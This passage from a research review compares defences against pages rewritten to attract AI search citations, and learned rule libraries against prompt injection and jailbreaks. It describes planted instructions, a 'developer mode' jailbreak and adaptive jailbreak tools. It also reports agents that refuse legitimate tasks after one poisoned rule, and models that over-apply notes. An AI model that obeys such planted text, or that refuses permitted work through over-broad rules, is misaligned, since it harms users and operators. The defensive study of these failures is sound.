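The wording of the prompt also puts it at a disadvantage. A model can follow the advice exactly and still cite the rewritten page if another page supports the same claim, and Li and colleagues would count that as a successful attack. A TFSG rule can forbid the citation outright. Some of the gap between the prompt and TFSG may therefore come from a stricter instruction, which a fixed warning could also contain.

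### What the rules add

Li and colleagues also tested each half of GEO Defender separately on GPT-5.5. The influence score in the table is their second measure of attack success. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, rated the rewritten page's influence on each answer from 0 to 4, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reranker | Guidance in the prompt | ASR (%) | Answers citing the rewritten page | Influence score | BER (%) |
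|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 45.45 | 280 | 31.13 | 89.66 |
| Ordinary | Static Safety Prompt | 36.36 | 224 | 20.86 | 71.67 |
| Ordinary | TFSG | 10.39 | 64 | 5.28 | 77.99 |
| Trained | None | 10.06 | 62 | 6.57 | 98.79 |
| Trained | TFSG | 5.03 | 31 | 3.13 | 86.68 |

The first three rows show the effect of written guidance most fairly, because the ordinary reranker passed the same 345 rewritten pages to the model each time. GPT-5.5 cited about 81% of these pages with no guidance, 65% with the fixed prompt and 19% with the TFSG library (the number of answers divided by 345).

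The library was also much more selective than the fixed prompt, which cut citations of good and bad pages about equally. TFSG reduced citations of rewritten pages by 77% and of good pages by 13%, so the rules helped GPT-5.5 tell them apart.

With guidance, GPT-5.5 also relied less on the rewritten pages it still cited. Among answers that cited the page, the average influence score was 2.7 out of 4 with no guidance, 2.3 with the fixed prompt and 2.0 with TFSG. These averages assume that answers that ignored the page scored zero, as the scoring instructions require. The option to keep a doubtful page as a fallback may partly explain the lower scores.

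The drawback is the loss of evidence. In 271 of the 616 cases, the ordinary reranker had already excluded the rewritten page, so rejecting a page in those cases could not prevent an attack. Li and colleagues do not report BER separately for these cases and did not run the defence on sets of ten clean pages. Such results would show how the library affects ordinary questions.

The rules add less when the trained reranker is already in place. ASR then falls from 10.06% to 5.03%, a drop of 31 answers, while BER falls from 98.79% to 86.68%. Li and colleagues don't state how many good pages the clean answers cited. If they cited three on average, the rules eliminated about 224 citations of good pages while preventing 31 citations of rewritten ones. An operator might accept that trade-off for medical questions but not for restaurant tips.

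If the library and the trained reranker worked independently, TFSG would remove 77% of the attacks that get past the reranker and leave an ASR of about 2.3%. The actual ASR is about twice that. The reranker and the library learned from the same practice cases, so they may catch and miss many of the same pages. The library is a large improvement for an operator who can't train a reranker, but a modest addition with a noticeable drawback for one who can.

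The published ASR figures have no confidence intervals, and the 616 cases are not independent because each question appears seven times. By a rough calculation, TFSG's effect with the ordinary reranker is far too large to be chance, even if the seven versions of a question always produced the same result. Its effect on top of the trained reranker is about 3.4 standard errors if all cases are independent, but only about 1.3 if the seven versions always produce the same result, and the true figure is presumably in between. This calculation ignores the pairing of cases between conditions. Accounting for it would probably make the estimates more precise.

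It is also uncertain how far these results apply to other models. Li and colleagues tested TFSG without the trained reranker only on GPT-5.5, the model that responded most to the fixed prompt. GPT-5.5 may follow advice about sources more readily than the other models.

### New rewriting tools and borrowed libraries

The full system protected against the *GEO* methods and RAID-GSEO about as well as it did against the three tools from the practice cases. Results varied more for GEO-SFE and IF-GEO, but both still succeeded much less often than with no defence. This is encouraging, since a defence that recognised only the patterns of those three tools would be of little use. Again, the trained reranker may account for much of the protection.

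All seven tools are published methods that rewrite a page automatically. *GEO-Flag* (2026) describes a detector trained on eight families of such tools, and reports that manual optimisation and small edits are harder to detect. It also cautions that detecting known methods does not guarantee detecting future ones. A shop owner who changes two sentences by hand might therefore be harder to stop than any attacker in GEO-DefenseBench.

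Li and colleagues next gave each target model the libraries built for the other four, with the trained reranker in place. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 4.06% to 9.09% over all 25 combinations. Averaging the published figures gives 6.20% for a model's own library and 7.25% for a borrowed one. In five of the 20 pairings with a borrowed library, it did better than the model's own. Most of the protection therefore carries over, which should help an operator who switches models.

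This benefit is easy to overestimate because Li and colleagues compare the borrowed libraries with no defence, when the relevant comparison is with the trained reranker alone. For GPT-5.5, the improvement is from 10.06% with the reranker alone to between 6.01% and 7.95% with the libraries, much smaller than the drop from 45.45% with no defence.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's library gave the lowest average ASR across the five models, at 5.58%. It was also the library whose Analyzer received no separate group of over-defence cases. The library may contain better rules or just be stricter. BER would help tell which, but the published transfer results include only ASR and the influence score.

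### How much of the benefit comes from learning?

Li and colleagues also measured ASR after each revision of the library. In all five models, the largest drop came with the first version. Later revisions had smaller effects and sometimes made the results slightly worse. Going by the researchers' numbering, the Analyzer wrote the first version from the six controlled contrasts, before the library had guided any practice answers. The other 30 cases, which supplied the target model's own successes and failures, seem to have contributed less.

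An operator may get most of the protection from a handful of well-chosen examples. This weakens the case that repeated learning from a model's own results is what makes TFSG work.

Li and colleagues did not test whether the rules needed to be learned from cases. Cai and colleagues did test this, in maths, by comparison with rules written from general knowledge. The TFSG prompt is also longer than the Static Safety Prompt and requires the model to judge the reliability of every page before choosing citations, and either difference could have helped. The test of successive revisions starts with no library, which might separate these effects, but the description doesn't make clear whether the model at that point received the TFSG instructions with an empty library or an ordinary prompt.

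Another study suggests that the procedure alone can matter a great deal. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models 600 shopping questions, each with a shortlist of products and pages about them. They rewrote one seller's page to promote a product that suited the user poorly, for example by hiding a limitation or claiming a feature it lacked. They then tried five fixed additions to the prompt or input. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the unsuitable product reached the model's top three recommendations, with the two most relevant additions and with a third that backfired in two of the models.

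| Fixed instruction | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| Require clear support for important claims | 64.5 | 67.3 | 88.2 |
| List supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking | 49.9 | 39.1 | 73.2 |
| Give a reason and citation for each recommendation | 64.6 | 85.8 | 93.2 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend less than one percentage point on either side of these figures, so chance is unlikely to explain the main differences. Listing the evidence first worked much better than a general warning, even though the instruction contained no lessons from earlier attacks. Asking for reasons and citations without this separate check was unreliable, and it made the overall ranking much worse in Gemma and Devstral.

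Wen and colleagues studied misleading product pages and smaller models, so their results don't show how much of TFSG's effect comes from its procedure. But they show that a short warning poorly represents fixed guidance in general. A better comparison would test the target model with the full TFSG prompt twice, first with an empty library and then with rules that a model wrote without seeing any cases, in the same length and format as the learned rules.

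### Did the answers remain good?

Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check whether GEO Defender made answers worse. GPT-5.5 compared each defended answer with one that the same target model had given from ten clean pages without a defence. The researchers did not tell it which answer was which, and they balanced the order of the two. A score of −2 means that the defended answer was much worse, 0 that the two were comparable, and 2 that the defended answer was much better.

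| Target model | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Worse (%) | Better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.12 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 | 23.4 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 | 23.2 | 32.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.03 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.15 | 23.5 | 30.4 |

The overall average is −0.01, and only GPT-5.5 shows a statistically clear decline, which is small. The judge preferred the clean answer in about a quarter of cases and the defended one in another quarter, and these preferences largely cancel out in the average. Some of them probably reflect ordinary variation between two answers to the same question, and comparing pairs of clean answers would have shown how many.

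These results apply to the full system. Li and colleagues don't report quality scores for TFSG with the ordinary reranker, a setup in which GPT-5.5 cited considerably fewer good pages.

GPT-5.5's double role as target and judge is a limited problem. ASR and BER are counts of citations, so they don't depend on a judge. In the quality test, both answers came from the same target model, so the judge's preference for its own style would not obviously favour either. The influence scores are more exposed to judging errors, and Li and colleagues report no check of their judge against people. In a related test in *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026), two people graded 150 answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had also graded. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the model's agreement with the two people was 0.74 and 0.87, and their agreement with each other was 0.73.

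### When the cited page is true

A more basic objection is that the rewritten pages keep their original facts, so many of the citations that Li and colleagues count as successful attacks may not have harmed the user.

Zheng and colleagues classify such pages in the opposite way. For each of 247 questions, they had a language model rewrite one page twice. Both versions had a clearer structure and more authoritative phrasing, but one kept the facts and the other added a false claim with invented support. The researchers treat the truthful version as legitimate optimisation and count blocking it as a false positive, so many of GEO Defender's successes would be errors under their definition.

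Their results give some support to the more lenient view. With no defence, three models were almost equally accurate when answering from the original pages and from the truthful rewrites: 86.6% and 88.1% respectively for Gemma 4, 88.9% and 87.9% for Qwen 3.5, and 82.4% and 83.0% for Llama 4 Scout. With the false version, the attack success rate averaged 55.7% (confidence interval 53.1% to 58.2%). An answer that repeated the false claim with a caveat or alongside the truth counted as half a success.

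Wen and colleagues found a similar contrast. When they rewrote a seller's page truthfully, including the product's main drawback, the product reached the top three in 3.4% of Gemma's answers, compared with 3.2% for the original page. Misleading rewrites raised the figure to 79.6%. The truthful version was a control for format and length, so a GEO tool might promote a product more effectively without lying.

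Accuracy doesn't measure the harm of displacing other sources. Li and colleagues' influence score comes closer, but it measures how much an answer depends on the rewritten page, not whether that dependence misleads readers. To show harm, a study would have to compare what readers learn from the two answers.

There is also no published test of whether TFSG helps against false pages. It might help, because the false pages in *Counter-GEO-Bench* use many of the same presentational techniques as the truthful ones. But a rule like the narrowed R7, which counts a named test in a page's favour, could backfire if an attacker has invented the test.

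### One page and a fixed attacker

Each GEO-DefenseBench case contains one rewritten page and nine alternatives, so a model can usually reject the page without losing its answer. An attacker who controls several pages can also fake the corroboration that many rules count as evidence of reliability. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* reports tests of this on 13 models. One page with forged institutional authority led models to endorse the attacker's product in 14.2% of cases. Three pages that seemed to agree independently raised this to 24.8%, and three pages that cited one another raised it to 37.2%. Success rose with the number of distinct sources. Repeating the same source made no difference, although it did in Schuster and colleagues' experiments with tables. A TFSG library learned from one bad page at a time includes no lessons from attacks that use several pages together.

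The attackers in GEO-DefenseBench also never respond to the defence. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated a publisher that does respond. Over five rounds, the publisher saw the search engine's current defence and rewrote its pages with AutoGEO. The search engine compared the old and new versions of the pages and had a language model extract rules describing the changes. It used these rules to label suspicious pages, move them down the prompt and write a warning to the answering model.

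This is fairly similar to TFSG, and it did badly. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, it removed less than 4% of the rewritten pages' visibility or none at all. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5 on shopping questions, where it removed 20%. Adding judgments about which facts the publisher had made easier to verify helped when the search engine also used them to reorder the pages, but not when the model received them only as text.

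The comparison has limits. Xu, Guo and Xiong used smaller and older models than Li and colleagues did, and their rules described suspicious rewriting but lacked TFSG's guards for good pages and its option to exclude a source. The measures also differ, since visibility reflects how prominently a page features in the answer, whereas ASR counts any citation. Even so, rules derived from past rewrites are clearly not enough alone, and TFSG's results can't show how it would fare against a publisher who had read the library.

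Other search systems could be easier to defend. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,520 research runs and found that GEO almost never made the attacker's product an agent's first choice. These agents searched repeatedly and compared what they found, so one polished page had less influence than it would in a prompt with five pages. Li and colleagues' pipeline searches only once, as a simple AI search engine does, so their ASR reductions may be weak evidence about tools that do longer research.

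As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated Li and colleagues' experiments or tried TFSG on models released since. Luo and colleagues' November survey lists GEO Defender as a defence that covers the whole path from retrieval to answer, but adds no new test of it. Replication would be particularly useful because results in this field depend heavily on how researchers measure them. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a study of ranking manipulation that is separate from the benchmark behind these questions, reports that changing only the evaluation script can alter a method's measured gain five-fold.

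## What do learned rule libraries against other attacks show?

TFSG's developers left several design choices untested. The target model reads every rule for every question, the library is fixed before use, and the rules take effect only if the model follows them. Other researchers have tried alternatives in rule libraries against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are requests crafted to make a model break its safety rules. Their experiments also offer evidence on whether rules should be learned from failures alone or from failures paired with harmless cases.

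These threats differ from the problem of choosing among sources in two ways. First, a model can ignore a command planted in a web page without depriving the user of anything they wanted, and it should refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, but it fails the user if it won't say which filter jugs remove lead because one shop has polished its page. Second, harm from these threats is easier to recognise. An agent's log shows whether it sent money to a stranger, but a reader can't tell from an answer about filter jugs that a GEO tool rewrote one of the sources. The results are therefore better evidence on how to write and apply rules than on how much protection to expect.

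### Rules from harmful episodes

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, describe SED, a system whose rule library starts empty and grows while an agent works. After each task, a judge reads the whole episode: the request, the agent's actions and its tool results. The judge is the same model as the agent, in a separate call, and doesn't see the benchmark's labels. If it finds harm, it records what went wrong and the evidence for it. Another model call then turns the episode into at most three rules, each with a scope, warning signs, responses and a note on the original harm. Harmless episodes and refusals add nothing to the library.

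SED keeps its rules in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. When a new rule resembles an old one, a model decides whether to merge them, put one above the other or group them under a broader rule. Before the next task, SED retrieves the three rules most similar to the request, with at most two from the same branch, and adds the general rules above them. It introduces the rules as mandatory, but with a warning that role-play, urgency and similar features don't justify a refusal on their own.

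Under one learned rule, if a request invents a "developer mode" with no restrictions, the model should reject the role-play but still do any harmless task inside it. SED retrieved the rule 303 times and counted 289 successes. Like the "helpful" tags in Pham and colleagues' experiment, this count doesn't show what the model would have done without the rule.

Le and colleagues tested SED on AgentDojo, where agents do everyday tasks such as paying bills, and attackers plant instructions in the files and messages the agents read. The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

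| Defence | ASR (%) | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.00 | 89.69 | 44.36 |
| Llama Guard 3 (safety classifier) | 49.32 | 92.78 | 42.36 |
| GuardAgent (checks each action) | 12.60 | 73.20 | 58.90 |
| SafeHarbor (retrieves prepared rules) | 11.90 | 89.69 | 78.19 |
| DRIFT (isolates planted instructions) | 3.69 | 86.60 | 76.08 |
| SED | 0.42 | 89.69 | 87.88 |

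SED almost eliminated successful attacks without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. It also nearly doubled the number of tasks completed under attack, which a defence that only refused suspicious tasks could not have done.

Because the library started empty, an attack success rate of 0.42% means the rules began blocking attacks after very few had succeeded. The attacks probably resembled one another. In published examples from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a related benchmark, the planted text has almost the same wording each time and is presented as an important message from the user. One rule could cover many such attacks. Pages rewritten by GEO tools also share features, but good pages have many of them too.

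SED was less effective on other benchmarks. On RedCode, which tests risky code, SED reduced ASR from 95.6% to 11.3%. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents help with multi-step harmful tasks, SED also lowered the score on harmless tasks from 67.3% to 63.1%.

### When the attacker adapts

Le and colleagues also ran SED against AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two programs that adapt to the defence, unlike the attackers in TFSG's tests. Both use the defended agent's replies to revise a jailbreak until it works or they run out of attempts. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a standard test set. The table compares SED's ASR with the lowest ASR among the four other defences, none of which learned during the test.

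| Target model | Attack | No defence (%) | Best fixed defence (%) | SED (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.00 | 79.70 | 17.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | X-Teaming | 50.00 | 35.21 | 7.81 |
| GLM-5.2 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.31 | 23.12 | 7.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | X-Teaming | 15.62 | 10.10 | 8.50 |
| Kimi K3 | AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.38 | 12.19 | 10.43 |
| Kimi K3 | X-Teaming | 28.13 | 13.90 | 10.51 |

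SED had a large advantage in the first three rows. In the other three, it beat SafeHarbor by only 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a test of 320 requests. The case for learning during use is therefore strongest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the easiest model to break.

These attackers could see the agent's replies but not the rules. In one run of 100 requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 98 times without a defence, after a median of three attempts. Against SED it succeeded ten times, after a median of 11.5. An attacker who had read the rules might need fewer attempts.

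Le and colleagues also added the parts of the library one at a time, again with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Added to the prompt | AutoDAN-Turbo ASR (%) | X-Teaming ASR (%) | RedCode ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.00 | 50.00 | 95.60 |
| Records of earlier successful attacks | 42.27 | 19.69 | 25.60 |
| Rules written from those records | 28.12 | 14.00 | 13.70 |
| Rules organised in a tree | 17.82 | 7.81 | 11.30 |

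The raw records alone account for 70 to 83% of the total reduction. Le and colleagues argue that a longer prompt can't explain the gains, since writing and organising rules shortens the stored text while protection improves. This argument is reasonable for those two steps but weaker for the first and largest drop, from adding the raw records, because they didn't compare the records with generic advice of the same length.

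To test whether a second check by the same model would have worked just as well, the researchers ran GuardAgent on the agent's own model, checking each proposed action against a fixed safety specification. AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded in 87.8% of cases and X-Teaming in 47.4%, so the model's ability to judge safety was evidently not enough by itself. However, SED's judge reads whole episodes and its rules go into the agent's own prompt, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from learning.

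### Failures alone or with contrasts?

SED learns only from harmful episodes. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, tested whether rules work better when they also describe what to allow. Their guard, Membrane, reads each request and either blocks it or passes it to the protected model. Each library entry pairs conditions for blocking a harmful request with conditions for permitting a similar harmless one. For example, an entry on persuasive requests about weapons blocks fictional or research framings that seek operational detail, but permits brainstorming defensive safety protocols.

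The researchers built up the library in steps, with Qwen3-8B as the guard. The table shows averages over unaltered harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak. False refusals are harmless requests that the system blocked.

| Library | HarmBench ASR (%) | HarmBench false refusals (%) | AgentHarm ASR (%) | AgentHarm false refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Raw past cases | 42.4 | 1.9 | 30.3 | 12.7 |
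| Rules for blocking only | 15.5 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Rules with exceptions, but no paired learning | 13.7 | 12.2 | 20.8 | 29.3 |
| Rules learned from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 13.2 |

Rules that only covered what to block stopped many more attacks than raw cases did. But compared with having no library, they tripled false refusals on HarmBench and nearly doubled them on AgentHarm. Giving the rules a place for exceptions hardly helped. When the system also learned from harmless counterparts to the attacks, false refusals fell to about the level without a library, and the attack success rate changed little.

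This is fairly direct evidence that contrasts help, because only the contents of the guard's library changed. It supports TFSG's use of false-positive guards and suggests that learning them requires enough good pages that resemble bad ones.

Most of the harmless HarmBench requests looked ordinary, which makes them fairly easy to permit. Choi and colleagues therefore tested the guard on two outside sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. On XSTest, the guard refused 16.0% of these requests without the library and 9.1% with it. On OR-Bench-Hard, the harder set, it refused 56.9% without the library and 33.5% with it. A third is still a high rate of refusal, but the benefit didn't depend on the researchers' own examples.

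Sometimes the difference between good and bad depends on the user. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTANTIBODY*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to handle requests for a report. Sending it to an outsider would fit the task, but this user wants to approve anything that leaves the company. Their system, AgentAntibody, learns such boundaries from the user's corrections. Each rule has conditions that should hold and exceptions that rule it out. The system measures how well a rule fits a piece of text by

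$$C = \frac{s_i+s_m+s_g}{3}\,G$$

where the three *s* scores, from 0 to 1, measure how closely the text matches the rule in the behaviour it seeks, the way it seeks it and its effect on the user's goal. *G* is the share of the rule's conditions that hold, or zero if an exception applies. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and both of two conditions met, *C* is 0.8. If only one condition holds, *C* is 0.4, and any exception makes it zero. The rule applies if *C* reaches the threshold set for that rule.

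Weng and colleagues built a benchmark of requests that fit the task but cross such a boundary. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 99.4% of the attacks succeeded without a defence. With AgentAntibody, 2.5% succeeded, and the agent still completed 99.0% of the legitimate tasks. Each of the four other defences either let nearly all the attacks through or prevented nearly all the legitimate tasks. But the benchmark covers only a few boundaries, such as payments to new recipients or payments of unusual amounts, so a handful of rules is enough to cover them.

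Defenders against GEO have a similar problem, because the operator's policy partly determines whether a polished but accurate sales page is acceptable. AgentAntibody's results suggest that a rule library can learn such a policy if someone keeps correcting the library.

### Frozen or updated in use?

To test whether further learning helps, Choi and colleagues left one attack at a time out of Membrane's initial library. They then exposed the system to that attack with the library either frozen or still learning. The table gives unweighted averages of the published rates for the six attacks. The figures for the learning library come from the end of each run.

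| Test | ASR, frozen → learning (%) | False refusals, frozen → learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 23.5 → 12.7 | 3.4 → 4.5 |
| AgentHarm | 43.6 → 20.0 | 6.4 → 13.8 |

Updating the libraries during use roughly halved attack success, but false refusals rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Some of that rise may come from having a fuller library, because the initial libraries were small and Membrane had similar false-refusal rates when it started with a full library that was not updated.

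A model from a different family supplied the feedback by judging each outcome without seeing the labels. Replacing its judgments with the correct labels changed the combined score for attacks and false refusals by at most 1.6 points on HarmBench. But every harmful request came with a prepared harmless counterpart, which an operator would have to find or write.

Le and colleagues froze SED's library after 100 requests while X-Teaming continued to attack GLM-5.2. Over the whole run, ASR was 23.4% without a defence, 13.4% with the frozen library and 9.4% with one that kept learning, so most of the reduction came from rules learned in the first 100 requests. In a separate test on harmless AgentHarm tasks, the agent scored 66.9% without a library, 64.7% with a frozen one and 63.1% with one that kept learning. The judge had mistaken some unusual but legitimate tasks for harmful ones.

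AgentAntibody updates its library by adding rules and editing old ones. When Weng and colleagues turned off editing, ASR rose from 3.8% to 6.1% on AgentDojo, from 11.7% to 18.7% on AgentDyn and from 2.5% to 5.6% on their own benchmark. Editing therefore helped, although rewriting notes was harmful in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' puzzle experiment. AgentAntibody makes only small changes, only to the rule involved in the error, and checks that the new version handles the case correctly before storing it. These limits may explain the different result, though the tasks also differ.

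An AI search operator would find it harder to get feedback for such updates. A user may notice an unauthorised payment, but few readers would know that an answer cited a page rewritten to attract citations.

Updating a library can also be a reasonable alternative to retraining. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen3-8B guard on the cases used to build Membrane's initial library, again leaving out the attack used in the test. On HarmBench, the fine-tuned guard let through an average of only 0.9% of attacks, compared with 12.7% for Membrane with continued learning. But it refused 17.5 to 20.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6 to 5.4% for Membrane. Neither is better for every purpose, though Membrane's entries are easier to inspect and delete. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses stored experience only to fine-tune a guard model, not when answering, so its results aren't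 evidence about written rules in a prompt.

### Every rule or only the relevant ones?

*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, August 2026) compares selected rules with a full library. The system first identifies the technique behind a request, such as role-play inside role-play, and retrieves at most two relevant rules. A separate model call decides whether to allow the request, refuse it softly or refuse it outright, and another call writes the answer. If an attack succeeds, the system adds a rule about the technique.

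When the researchers put every rule in the prompt instead, attacks succeeded substantially more often. The researchers suggest the model no longer had a clear signal about which rules applied. In a separate test, retrieving one rule worked about as well as retrieving two. The comparison with the full library used only one attack, CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code. It also covered only two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. TFSG's much stronger target models may cope better with a short library.

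A further relevance check had less effect in Membrane. After finding similar entries, Membrane has a model discard those that don't apply. In one experiment, removing this check raised ASR by 3.6 points on HarmBench and 3.0 on AgentHarm. In a later version, adding it lowered ASR by 2.0 and 0.6 points. The check also caused most of the delay. Membrane took about 13 seconds per HarmBench request with it and two without it.

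Retrieval can also miss the relevant rule. Le and colleagues list this as a common reason for SED's remaining failures. SED chooses rules by their similarity to the user's request, before the agent has read any documents. That would be a poor method for questions about filter jugs, because a question's wording gives little indication of how a page might mislead. AgentAntibody instead compares its rules with the outside text that could influence the agent. A source-use library that retrieved rules would probably need to compare them with the pages in the same way.

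### Advice or enforcement?

Hu and Hooi also removed the call that decides how to respond and gave the model the retrieved rules only as reminders. The model often complied with the jailbreak anyway, and attack success again rose substantially. This resembles a model recognising a bad source but failing to act on that knowledge, except that here the model already had a rule describing the attack.

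In the full system, a decision to refuse outright adds an instruction to the prompt that the model must begin with a set apology, keep its answer under 80 words and give no operational details. Against CodeChameleon, this system reduced the attack success rate from 57.0% to 1.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 58.0% to 1.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. A fixed safety prompt left the rates at 57.0% and 56.8%.

The enforcing step is still text, so a model could ignore it. For these two models, the ablation is good evidence that a separate decision and a specific order work better than a reminder, but it doesn't show that reminders are always too weak. SED also supplies its rules as text, without a separate decision for each request, and it worked well on larger and newer models. Some of its remaining failures occurred with a relevant rule already in the prompt. In one set of tests, Le and colleagues gave every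 defence an extra check that could block unsafe tool calls, so those results can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the check.

Enforcement can also block too much legitimate work. AgentAntibody normally removes the suspicious text, restricts one action, changes the plan or asks the user. When Weng and colleagues made it abandon the whole task instead, attack success stayed the same or fell slightly, but the completion rate under attack fell from 57.5% to 13.8% on AgentDojo and from 99.0% to 21.0% on their own benchmark.

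The equivalent in AI search would be refusing to answer because one page looks manipulated. A more targeted system could use a separate model call to judge the pages and ordinary code to remove the rejected ones before the target model answers. TFSG instead leaves such pages in the prompt.

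## How can learned guidance become too restrictive or be corrupted?

In the invented example of R7, one manipulated shop page led to a rule that then excluded a university's test of bicycle helmets. The lesson from the shop page was true, but the rule over-generalised it. TFSG could narrow R7 because its practice cases also record good pages that the model wrongly rejected. A library built only from attacks may keep the broad rule, which an attacker can exploit.

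### One attack and one over-broad rule

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) showed that learned guidance can become too restrictive in SED, which learns rules from harmful episodes. They used AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, with a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the agent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the judge and rule writer. An instruction planted in content that the agent read led it to add an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly identified the harm. SED should have learned to ignore membership changes requested by untrusted content, but it could produce a rule that treated membership changes themselves as unsafe.

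The researchers then froze the library and gave the agent five legitimate requests about invitations and channel membership, along with four unrelated tasks. They did this ten times. For comparison, they used an SED library that had learned from a different injection.

With the comparison library, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests. After the bad episode, it completed only 18 and refused at least one in every run, though it still completed all the unrelated tasks. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts, whereas it had succeeded in all six against an agent with no library. An operator who monitored only attacks would therefore have missed the drop in completed requests.

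One bad episode was enough to broaden the rule, and adding more did not broaden it further. The rule stayed in the library during later harmless use. The success rate recovered to about 60–65%, but the agent still had trouble with requests to add several people at once.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The agent completed 36% of the legitimate requests in the first batch of runs and 52% in a second batch of ten, with overlapping confidence intervals (24–50% and 38–65%). In both batches, every run scored below the comparison library, which had a perfect score.

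### Where the attack failed

The attack works only if the agent first follows the planted instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each failed to follow it in all 16 trials, eight in Slack and eight in a simulated bank. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not follow it in any of the 16 trials of a separate banking test. Because these three newer models did no harm, SED had no harmful behaviour to learn from. Nemotron followed the instruction in 15 of 16 trials and gpt-oss-120b in 13. The attack made gpt-oss-120b refuse legitimate requests too, although the effect was weaker and more variable.

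Noor and Jiang also made five more direct attempts to corrupt SED, and all failed. They could not get an attacker's text copied into a rule, bury a useful rule under others or make SED merge rules into an unsafe one. The judge rejected false claims of harm in all ten tests, and it detected the overall effect in all three tests where harm was split across innocent-looking steps. These are small tests of one system, but they suggest SED's main weakness is how it generalises from real attacks.

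Over-broad rules also appeared without an attacker. The judge sometimes labelled legitimate behaviour harmful, such as adding a colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it, and SED then learned to restrict that behaviour. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens. The judge in Le and colleagues' study made similar mistakes. For example, it misjudged a harmless task that involved paying an investigator through a hidden web service, a step that looks suspicious out of context.

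In Le and colleagues' tests, even rules learned from genuine attacks led to more refusals of harmless tasks. With a frozen library of 14 rules learned from 11 harmful episodes, refusals on harmless AgentHarm tasks rose from 0% to 5.1%.

### Writing a rule too broadly and applying it too broadly

Over-generalisation can happen when a model writes a rule or when it uses one. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, separate the two. Let *H* be an experience, *m* the note a model writes about it, and sc the set of situations that each covers. The note is too broad if

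$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus\mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\varnothing$$

which means that it covers at least one situation where the lesson from *H* doesn't hold. A rule shortened to "distrust shops" is too broad in this sense. If the rule is correctly limited to claims about lead removal but the model uses it to reject a shop's price list, the mistake lies in the application.

Liang and colleagues found both problems in experiments with no attacker. In one, users told Claude models to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, and the models wrote notes for future sessions. On the researchers' five-level scale, 93% of the 599 notes were broader than the instruction. But a note's breadth did not consistently predict how often the model later took unsafe actions. Giving two models raw transcripts of the same conversations, which can't be broader than the experience they record, also raised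 their rate of unsafe actions from almost zero to between 10% and 60%. So reading the rules is not enough to tell whether a model will over-apply them.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to choosing sources, users described how uncritical feedback had hurt them, and the models took notes on this. When Claude Opus 4.7 later judged 40 sound arguments, it alleged flaws about 60% of the time with these notes and about 1% of the time without them. Three of the other four Claude models also alleged flaws in roughly half the cases or more. A model that has learned to look hard for weak sources might similarly find fault with good ones.

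### Two repairs

Noor and Jiang tried two ways to keep SED's rules narrow. The first, which they took from Membrane, was to show the rule writer a matched benign example, meaning a legitimate request that resembles the attack. The second was an automatic test of each new rule's breadth:

1. A model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind, such as inviting one colleague or adding several.
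2. Ordinary code checks whether the rule includes a condition about who made the request or where the instruction came from. A model also checks whether the rule would block the invented requests.
3. If either check fails, the rule writer narrows the rule, with at most two attempts.
4. SED stores the new version if it is no longer too broad and still detects the original attack. If neither attempt succeeds, SED stores the narrowest version that detects the attack.

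The table shows the percentage of legitimate requests that each agent completed. For gpt-oss-120b, it includes only requests that the model could reliably complete before the attack.

| Library | Nemotron (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52 | 44 |
| Poisoned, with a matched benign example | 82 | 72 |
| Poisoned, with the breadth test | 88 | 60 |
| Not poisoned | 100 | 100 |

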